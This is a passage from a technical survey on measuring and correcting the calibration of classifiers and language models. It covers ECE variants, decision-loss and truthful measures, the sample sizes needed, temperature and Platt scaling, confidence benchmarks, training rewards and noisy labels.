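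Binned ECE is biased upward because it uses the same outcomes to decide whether the model is overconfident or underconfident and to measure by how much, so it counts every chance deviation as an error. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid this bias by using separate cases for the two steps. They divide the test cases into five parts and use four of them to predict whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each score. On the fifth part, they measure the average gap in the predicted direction, then repeat the process for the other parts. Predicting the wrong direction lowers the estimate, so on average it can't exceed the true error.

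To test this method against known calibration errors, Berta and colleagues took the scores of 176 real two-category classifiers, fitted a curve relating these scores to actual outcomes, and drew new outcomes from the curve. Most estimators that look for and measure errors on the same cases, a group that includes binned ECE, were too high in 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. But V-ECE tends to be too low, with a median of 84% of the true error. Equal-mass binned ECE was about as accurate overall, so V-ECE's main advantage with two categories is that we know the direction of its bias. Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator can be completely unbiased, even in a very simple setting.

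*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces bins with a moving average over nearby scores that gives closer ones more weight, so a tiny change in a score can't move a case abruptly from one bin to another. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method avoids an arbitrary choice of window width by setting the width equal to the final error, so a badly calibrated model gets a wide window and a well-calibrated one a narrow window. Smoothing removes the arbitrary bin boundaries but still has the slow n^(−1/3) rate.

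### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far a model's scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In their two-case example, we could move 0.499 and 0.501 to 0.5, so this distance is at most 0.001, although the true ECE is 0.499. In the example with 0.82 and 0.88, we could change every score to 0.85, so the distance is at most 0.03, compared with an ECE of 0.10.

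*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that calculating the exact distance is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Błasiok and colleagues identify several measures that approximate the distance. For researchers who want to keep binned ECE, they suggest shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the distance. With ten bins, this adds 0.1, which is too much to support a claim of very small error.

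A small distance from calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose a doctor accepts the model's answer only if its score is at least 0.85. In the example, the doctor accepts the answers scored 0.88, of which 78% are right, and rejects those scored 0.82, of which 92% are right. This doctor would do better to reverse the rule.

### The Brier score

The Brier score requires no bins, but it also reflects discrimination (how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones), which makes it hard to interpret as a measure of calibration. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) uses it to compare the calibration of 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The baseline is a guesser who picks one of four options at random and states 25% confidence. This guesser is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models scored worse, but the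 Brier score alone doesn't show whether they had poor calibration, poor discrimination, or both. The benchmark also reports ECE with 10 bins and average confidence minus accuracy, which shows whether a model is overconfident.

### The loss to someone who trusts the score

Calibration error matters for decisions only if it changes what people do. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest. It rains on 20% of the first group of days and 80% of the second, so ECE is 0.20. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would never change their choice. But someone who takes an umbrella at 30% would carry it on the 40% days, even though the true chance of rain is only 20%.

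Hu and Wu define calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that anyone who trusts the forecasts could gain from correcting them, across all possible decisions with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because CDL is a worst case, the loss to a particular doctor with a known threshold could be much smaller. CDL always lies between ECE squared and twice ECE. For the rain forecasts, their formulas give a CDL between 0.10 and 0.20.

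U-calibration is a weaker measure of the same kind, which compares the forecasts with the best constant forecast instead of with corrected forecasts. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says 75% on every rainy day and 25% on every dry day. Nobody would do better with a constant forecast of 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. But both forecasts are off by 25 percentage points, and people with decision thresholds below 25% or above 75% would benefit from a correction.

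A serious practical problem with CDL is that a perfectly calibrated model can look miscalibrated when CDL is measured on a sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each score occurs only once in any sample, so with hindsight we could replace every score with the actual outcome, 0 or 1, and make perfect decisions. The measured CDL is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample is.

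To solve this, they assume that people round the score before acting on it, for example by treating 0.8713 as 0.87. Many cases then share a score and can't be fitted separately in hindsight. Their measure, soft-binned CDL, sets the amount of rounding automatically. The table compares it with other measures. The last column gives the order of the error for a perfectly calibrated model in a sample of n cases.

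| Measure | Does a low value limit the loss to decision-makers? | Error from chance |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | Yes, if they take scores at face value | Doesn't shrink |
| Binned ECE or Smooth ECE | Yes, if they round or blur the scores first | n^(−1/3) |
| Smooth calibration error, an approximation to distance from calibration | No | n^(−1/2) |
| Cutoff calibration error | Only for corrections that keep scores in the same order | n^(−1/2) |
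| Soft-binned CDL | Yes, if they round the scores first | n^(−1/2) × log n |

Soft-binned CDL comes closest to what an evaluation of decision support needs, but its guarantee depends on people rounding the scores as instructed and then choosing the best action, which doctors may not do.

### Truthful measures

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. ECE is not truthful. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports them exactly has a measured ECE of at least 1/3, because each value occurs once and the outcome is always 0 or 1. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE close to zero in a large sample. Developers who select models by ECE alone may therefore choose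 a less informative model over a better one.

"A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure" introduces the first such measure, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). A cutoff between 0 and 1 divides the cases into those with scores below it and those with scores at or above it. For each group, the difference between the sum of the scores and the number of events is squared. ATB is the sum of the two squares divided by n², where n is the number of cases, averaged over all possible cutoffs.

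ATB is truthful because its expected value splits into the error relative to the true probabilities, which is zero for an honest forecaster, and random variation in the outcomes, which no forecaster can affect. ECE does not split this way, because the effect of chance on it depends on how the forecaster groups the cases.

ATB values are hard to interpret. For the 100 answers with scores of 0.82 and 0.88, ATB is only 0.0003, because few cutoffs fall between the two scores and the errors cancel at every other cutoff.

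ATB assumes that the forecaster makes all the predictions before seeing any outcomes, as in a typical test of a classifier. If outcomes arrive between predictions, a forecaster can use later predictions to hide earlier errors. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of fair coin tosses followed by a run of certain zeros and then a run of certain ones. An honest forecaster predicts 50%, then 0%, then 100%. If the tosses produced more ones than zeros, a dishonest forecaster could keep predicting 50% for some of the certain zeros until the 50% group had equal numbers of each, and finish with an ECE of zero.

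Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can completely remove the advantage from dishonest forecasting while still separating calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in large samples. Their method makes this advantage extremely small by subtracting an allowance for chance from an existing calibration measure, then adding a small multiple of the Brier score.

### How many cases does "ECE below 0.02" require?

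The number of test cases needed to measure calibration error depends on the model's scores, the number of bins and how certain we want to be. We can estimate a minimum from the gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has scores around 0.9 and we use 15 equal-mass bins. With 1,000 cases, its average expected calibration error (ECE) would be about 0.029, so it would usually fail a test that requires an ECE below 0.02. It takes about 2,150 cases to bring the average down to 0.02, and about 34,000 to bring it down to 0.005. With scores around 0.5, we would need nearly three times as many cases.

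These calculations ignore cancellation within bins. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, includes it and derives a formula for the number of cases needed to estimate ECE to within δ:

n ≈ L × (error rate) ÷ δ³

Here L is the fastest rate at which the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as the score changes. With L = 1, an error rate of 15% and a precision of δ = 0.02, the formula gives 18,750 cases. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for language models, has 14,042, which gives a precision of about 0.022. A single MMLU subject with 250 questions would give a precision of only 0.084. The formula describes the hardest case and sets an unknown constant to 1, so it gives only a rough estimate of the number of cases needed.

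A formal guarantee takes far more cases. An error bound in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) implies that with about 280,000 correctly labelled cases, we can be 95% sure that chance moves a 15-bin ECE by no more than 0.01. If we then measured 0.01 or less, we could claim an error below 0.02, but only if cancellation within the bins was negligible. The bound is conservative, so fewer cases would often be enough.

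A few hundred test cases can't support a claim of "ECE below 0.02", and a few thousand support it only weakly. A convincing claim usually requires tens of thousands. A confidence interval from resampling the test cases doesn't remove this problem because, as Roelofs and colleagues point out, resampling can show how much an estimate varies but not how biased it is.

Choosing which cases to label can reduce the number needed. Wang tested a method that concentrates labels at the scores where they are most informative. With 2,000 labelled MMLU questions, the method's average error was between 0.008 and 0.009 for three language models. Labels are still necessary because a calibrated model and a miscalibrated one can produce identical answers and scores, so asking the model to check itself can't guarantee an accurate estimate.

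A large calibration error is much easier to establish than good calibration. In the experiment on open conjectures, a calibrated model with similar scores would have had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.08 by chance, far below the measured 0.513. But the 50 knee X-rays in Baltay and colleagues' study would be too few to show good calibration. If the scores were around 0.7 and we used five bins of ten X-rays, even a calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.11 by chance.

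The 0.02 threshold is also easier for accurate models to meet. A model that is right 98% of the time and always states 100% confidence has an ECE of exactly 0.02, even though it is just as confident when it is wrong. A stricter test would set δ equal to the error rate. Wang's formula then requires about 2,500 cases for a model that is wrong 2% of the time and 10,000 for one that is wrong 1%.

These numbers apply to a single group of cases. If the claim must also hold for a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients, a random sample must be 20 times as large to include enough of that subgroup.

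## How well calibrated current models are and how their scores are corrected

Research in 2005 found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two categories. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this was no longer true of the larger networks that had since become standard. They compared a 5-layer image classifier from the 1990s with a modern 110-layer one on pictures from 100 categories. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the modern network was more accurate but substantially overconfident.

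The likely cause of this overconfidence is how the networks are trained. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, a penalty of −log(p) for each image, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct category. The penalty is 0.105 if p is 0.9 and only 0.010 if p is 0.99. A large network eventually classifies almost every training image correctly, but it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. The extra confidence is unjustified on new images, because the network still makes mistakes on them.

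In one run, the penalty on new images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who kept the most accurate version would therefore have kept an overconfident one. Guo and colleagues also found larger calibration errors in networks with more layers, wider layers or less weight decay (a technique that keeps a network's internal numbers small), but they don't claim to have shown that these features cause overconfidence.

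### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues then tested several ways to correct a network's scores after training. A simple method called temperature scaling worked surprisingly well on most datasets.

A classifier first calculates a number called a logit for each category. Logits can be positive or negative and don't add up to anything in particular. To turn them into probabilities, the classifier raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Temperature scaling adds one step at the start, which is to divide every logit z by the same positive number T:

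probability of a category = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all categories

Suppose a classifier sorts lung nodules into three categories and gives one nodule logits of 4, 2 and 1. The table shows the category probabilities before and after scaling with T = 2.

| | Malignant | Benign | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| exp(logit) | 54.60 | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| Original probability | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
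| Logit ÷ 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| exp(logit ÷ 2) | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.65 |
| Scaled probability | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

The confidence score falls from 84.4% to 62.9%, but the answer is still "malignant". Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, and a larger logit always gives a larger probability, so the top answer can't change. Temperature scaling therefore can't reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

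However, temperature scaling can change which of two cases has the higher confidence score. Suppose one nodule has logits of 4, 3 and −6, and another has 4, 2 and 2. Their confidence scores are 73% and 79%. With T = 2, they become 62% and 58%, so the first nodule now ranks higher. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC if there are three or more categories, but not if there are two, because the order of the cases then stays the same.

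Developers choose T using labelled cases held back from training. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) gives the standard procedure, which is to find the T with the lowest total negative log-likelihood on those cases. Suppose a classifier with two categories gives each of 100 held-back nodules a score of 95% and is right about 80 of them. The negative log-likelihood is lowest if the score becomes 80%. The two logits differ by 2.94 at a score of 95% and by 1.39 at 80%, so T should be 2.94 ÷ 1.39, or about 2.12.

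A single T rarely corrects all the scores a model gives on real cases. In the reliability table in the previous section, the model was underconfident in its lowest bin and overconfident in its higher bins. A T above 1 lowers every score, so it would improve calibration in the higher bins but worsen it in the lowest.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, uses two numbers instead of one. For a classifier with two categories, let z be the logit for "malignant". The corrected probability of malignancy is

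1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

where developers choose a and b to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-back cases. Temperature scaling is the special case where a is 1 ÷ T and b is zero. The offset b moves all the probabilities towards one category, which is useful if a model calls too many nodules malignant. It can also change the top answer. If z is 0.4, the original probability of malignancy is 60%. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, it becomes 31%, so the answer changes to "benign" and the developers have to measure accuracy again.

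Isotonic regression corrects scores without assuming a particular formula. It replaces them with a series of steps that never go down as the original score rises, choosing the steps that minimise the squared error on held-back cases. Suppose a model is right about 50% of the answers it scores at 60%, 70% of those at 70%, 65% of those at 80% and 85% of those at 90%, with equally many answers at each score. Accuracy falls between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and gives both their average, 67.5%. The corrected scores are 50%, 67.5%, 67.5% and 85%.

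Isotonic regression can raise some scores and lower others, but this flexibility requires more data. If the five highest-scoring held-back cases all happen to be correct, the method gives 100% to every future case with a score that high. With only a few hundred labelled cases, a method with one or two adjustable numbers is usually safer.

### Why a correction can fail on another population

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-back cases and the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the mix of cases and the relationship between each input and its correct answer stay the same. Hospitals often differ in both.

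Suppose a developer corrects a model's scores at a cancer centre where half of the nodules are malignant, and a corrected score of "malignant, 80%" is right 80% of the time. A screening clinic then adopts the model. Malignant nodules there look like those at the cancer centre, and so do benign ones, but only 10% of the clinic's nodules are malignant, so benign nodules outnumber malignant ones by 9:1. Among nodules scored "malignant, 80%", the ratio of malignant to benign therefore falls from 4:1 at the centre to 4:9 at the clinic, where the score is right only 31% of the time.

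Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it never moves a probability across 50% when there are two categories. The clinic needs an offset like the b in Platt scaling. If it knows that 10% of its nodules are malignant, it can apply the offset without new labels by subtracting log(9), or about 2.2, from the logit for "malignant".

Other differences are harder to correct. If the clinic's scanner produces blurrier images, the model could make more mistakes at every score, and the clinic would have to label some of its own cases to find out how many. A single correction fitted to pooled data from two hospitals can be wrong at both. If answers with a certain score are right 80% of the time at one hospital and 95% at the other, a correction fitted to equal numbers of these answers from each would give about 87.5%.

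Evaluations of AI assistance can create the same problem through their choice of cases. If a model's scores are accurate at the screening clinic but researchers test it on a set where half of the nodules are malignant, a score of 31% will correspond to a true malignancy rate of about 80%, so the readers will see scores that are much too low.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in three main ways, which can give very different numbers for the same answer.

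A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability of that token can serve as its confidence score, and developers can apply temperature scaling to it. This works less well for longer answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Companies also often restrict access to token probabilities.

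Reasoning also makes token probabilities less useful as confidence scores. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that if a model has already written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the next "C" will have a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. The token probability then mostly measures whether the model repeats its own conclusion.

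Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without token probabilities by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. If 7 out of 10 answers match, the score is 70%. This takes several times as much computation as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a score of 100%.

Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. This measure works with any model and needs only one response, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that the number may partly depend on how the prompt describes the task.

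In tests of GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities and stated confidence had similar ECE, though stated confidence was often slightly better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a much larger difference for three small models solving mathematics problems. ECE was between 0.68 and 0.75 for token probabilities and between 0.15 and 0.36 for stated confidence. The models had to show their work before they answered, which may explain some of this difference.

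When a model states its confidence as a number, users have no logits to rescale, but developers can still fit isotonic regression to the stated numbers. The benefit depends on how much those numbers vary. If a model states 95% for nearly every answer, a correction can lower that number but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. On one task, Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence scores from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for models trained to reason at length.

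### Overconfidence on hard questions

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

LifeEval is a test designed to separate difficulty from subject matter. The model is given a person's sex and current age and guesses the age at which they will die. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the true probability.

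For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence was lower for the harder task, but the difference was too small. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

This makes it difficult to use one correction for a language model's confidence everywhere. A correction fitted to the hardest LifeEval questions would lower the model's confidence, but the easiest questions require raising it.

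*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports similar behaviour in AI agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. As in the experiment on open conjectures, the models estimated their chance of success before starting. GLM-5.2, a large model, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, was overconfident by 38 and 41 points. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32.

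### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, tests models' stated confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter require spatial reasoning, a quarter require precise arithmetic, and a quarter ask for specific words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The rest ask for facts that are practically impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times.

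Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 after rounding. Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. The table shows these seven models and the only human tester. The "constant confidence" column gives the Brier score that each would get by stating its own overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
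|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

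The random guesser is a misleading baseline for judging confidence. It is right only 25% of the time, and outcomes that rare are easier to predict than outcomes near 50%. Compared with a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, Claude Opus 4.1 did fairly well, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Flash-Lite stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer, and the answers it gave high confidence were often wrong.

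The table also shows that the two best models reached nearly the same Brier score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often, while Claude Opus 4.6 had more informative confidence scores. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores alone barely support this conclusion, because the two scores differ by less than the variation between runs. Smooth ECE, which replaces bins with a moving average, supports it better, at 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini.

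With only 200 questions, the smallest ECE values are hard to distinguish from chance error. In the previous section's example with 200 nodules, even a perfectly calibrated model had an average ECE of about 0.045. The comparison with people is even weaker because it used only one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since the test, so its ranking is weak evidence about their current ones.

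### An audit of AI agents

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models, most of them newer than those in ConfidenceBench. Each model, working as an agent, searched a folder of financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The folder contained only the relevant documents in the "clean" condition, and many irrelevant ones as well in the "buried" condition.

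OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence for nearly everything and was correct about 82% of the time. In the clean condition, all 123 of its scores were 90 or higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of scores.

| Model and condition | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, clean | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, buried | 90–100 | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
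| Fable 5, clean | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5, clean | 80–89 | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% |
| Fable 5, buried | 90–100 | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| Fable 5, buried | 80–89 | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% |

Sánchez describes Fable 5 as close to calibrated in the clean condition, but this refers only to its scores of 90 or higher. Its scores in the 80s were about 20 points too high in both conditions. Across all of its answers, with Sánchez's four confidence bands as bins, its ECE is about 0.05 in the clean condition and 0.10 in the buried one. The figures for GPT-5.6-sol are about 0.16 and 0.19.

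The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" when the recorded answer was "$8.4 million". A version that accepted such alternatives changed 46 answers from wrong to right, across six models and two conditions. If these were spread evenly, they would raise each accuracy figure by about 3 percentage points, much less than GPT-5.6-sol's gap of 16. But the changes might be uneven, and two of the 41 questions were faulty. The overconfidence is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

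Some models can also decline to answer, which works as a very coarse confidence score. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. These results don't show whether the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

### How training affects confidence

Companies usually refine language models using people's ratings of the models' answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that this could teach a model to overstate its confidence if raters prefer confident answers. Miao and Ungar note that models trained to follow instructions are more overconfident than the versions they started from.

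Another common method rewards a model only for correct answers. Stated confidence then has no effect on the reward, so the model has no direct incentive to be calibrated. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, compare this method with rewards that also depend on confidence. One of these subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score:

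reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 90%, its reward is 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.27. If it states 60%, the average is 0.36, the highest possible. The model also can't gain by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0%, because the reward for that is 0.

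This reward corrects only part of the problem. Before training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. A model learns only from rewards for the confidence levels it states, so if it rarely states low confidence, it gets little feedback about it. One model trained with the reward was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

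Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage before the reward training, in which the model learns to state a wider range of confidence scores. They collect 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target score halfway between the success rate for that question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. Across all 50 answers, the targets average 40%, the same as the success rate. For wrong answers, the model learns only the confidence score, so that it doesn't imitate the faulty reasoning.

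The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, a small model that they trained on mathematics and tested on both mathematics and other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
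| Reward that includes confidence | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Extra stage, then the same reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Rewarding confidence more than halved ECE in mathematics without reducing accuracy, and the extra stage reduced it further. But ECE was about twice as high on other subjects as in mathematics, even after the extra stage. Calibration learned in training, like a temperature fitted at one hospital, may therefore not carry over to different data.

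### Internal signals and stated confidence

A language model's internal calculations can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar recorded the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a model calculates as it processes text. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict how often the model would answer each question correctly over 50 attempts. In one model, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt never mentioned confidence.

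They fitted another probe to predict the confidence the model would state. The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For these two probes it was below 0.04, so moving the activations along one direction would barely affect the other probe's output. Two random directions in such a large space would also be almost perpendicular, so the two signals are nearly unrelated rather than in conflict.

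A conflict did appear when the prompt asked the model to state its confidence and solve the problem in the same response. Miao and Ungar measured how the model's average activations differed between high and low confidence, and between high and low accuracy. The cosine similarity between these two differences reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both. This suggests that asking for confidence separately may produce more accurate scores, although Miao and Ungar tested this only on small models.

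They also used the internal signal to correct stated confidence. For each question, a probe estimated the model's chance of answering correctly, and isotonic regression calibrated the estimate. They then adjusted the model's activations so that it would state a confidence close to the calibrated estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

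Adjusting the activations may be unnecessary in decision support, because a developer could show users the probe's calibrated estimate instead. Both methods require labelled questions similar to those users will ask and access to the model's internal activations, which companies rarely provide for their best models.

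## Measuring calibration when the labels are noisy or disputed

The calibration measures described so far count an answer as correct if it matches the recorded label. Unreliable labels can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident or a badly calibrated one look perfect. The remedy depends on why the labels are unreliable.

### Label errors and genuine disagreement

Some questions have one true answer that annotators sometimes miss. A lung nodule either contains cancer cells or it doesn't, so if three radiologists call it malignant and one calls it benign, at least one of them is wrong.

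Other questions have no single answer. For each pair of sentences in the ChaosNLI dataset, 100 people judged whether the first sentence made the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of whether an elderly woman who makes a design on a loom is sewing. Of the 100 annotators, 35 chose "correct", 34 "incorrect" and 31 "neither". The answer depends on what people count as sewing, so more facts about the woman wouldn't settle it.

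Calibration has a different target in each case. Among nodules scored at 90%, 90% should be malignant, whatever the radiologists think. The loom question has no true rate, so a score can at most match the share of people who would give each answer, which researchers call the annotator distribution.

Which target applies depends on whether further evidence, such as a biopsy, would settle the question. If it would, the disagreement is error, even if the annotators are experts and nobody ever does the biopsy. We can't tell this from the votes alone, because a 70–30 split could come from radiologists who each miss 30% of cancers or from two reasonable readings of a sentence. Careless annotators can also make errors on a question that has more than one reasonable answer, and Baan and colleagues describe separating error from real disagreement as an important challenge.

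Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, treat disagreement among dermatologists about whether a skin lesion is malignant as part of the task, not as error. But a biopsy can settle whether the lesion is malignant, so by that standard the disagreement is error. When a photograph doesn't contain enough information to identify a melanoma, the score should give the probability of melanoma, which can differ from the share of dermatologists who would diagnose one.

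### How label errors distort calibration

Suppose an annotator labels nodules as malignant or benign. Let a be the probability that they label a benign nodule malignant, and b the probability that they label a malignant nodule correctly. Let m(z) be the share of nodules with score z that are actually malignant.

Malignant labels at score z come from two groups. A share m(z) of the nodules are malignant, and the annotator labels a fraction b of them malignant. The other 1 − m(z) are benign, and the annotator labels a fraction a of them malignant. The observed rate of malignant labels is therefore

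b × m(z) + a × (1 − m(z)) = a + (b − a) × m(z)

Suppose an annotator labels 5% of benign nodules (a = 0.05) and 85% of malignant nodules (b = 0.85) as malignant, and a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 nodules a 90% probability of malignancy. Of these nodules, 900 are malignant, and the annotator labels 765 of them correctly. The annotator also labels 5 of the 100 benign nodules malignant. That makes 770 malignant labels, or 77%, so the model looks overconfident by 13 percentage points.

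Among cases scored 10%, the same annotator labels 13% malignant, so the model looks slightly underconfident. The two kinds of error cancel only at a score of 25%. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.06.

The opposite mistake, accepting a poorly calibrated model, is more dangerous. A model that gives these 1,000 nodules a score of 77% would look perfectly calibrated against the annotator's labels, although 90% of the nodules are malignant. If developers use those labels to recalibrate a model that correctly gives a score of 90%, they will lower the score to 77%.

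### Why more data or a majority vote may not help

Labelling more nodules makes the estimate of 77% more precise but doesn't move it towards 90%. Averaging the labels of several annotators with the same error rates also leaves it at 77%.

A majority vote can reduce the bias but rarely removes it entirely. If three annotators with these error rates make independent mistakes, their majority vote detects 94% of malignant nodules and wrongly flags 0.7% of benign ones. The rate of malignant labels at a score of 90% rises to about 85%, still 5 points too low. Hanada and Futami prove that a fixed voting or averaging rule recovers the true rate at every score only if it is right on average for both categories. A vote meets this condition only if it never makes a mistake.

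If annotators miss most positive cases, a majority vote makes the labels worse. In the cadaver study described earlier, ordinary dental X-rays revealed 27% of the lesions found in tissue samples. If three readers each detected 27% of lesions independently, a majority vote would detect about 18%.

### Correcting for known error rates

If we know a and b, we can reverse the formula. In October 2026, Hanada and Futami proposed replacing each label A, coded 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, with a corrected label:

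corrected label = (A − a) ÷ (b − a)

In the nodule example, "malignant" becomes 1.1875 and "benign" becomes −0.0625. These numbers are not valid probabilities for individual nodules, but their average is right. The 770 malignant labels add up to 914.375 and the 230 benign labels to −14.375, for a total of 900, or 90% of the 1,000 nodules. Computing binned ECE with the corrected labels instead of the recorded ones estimates the calibration error against the truth.

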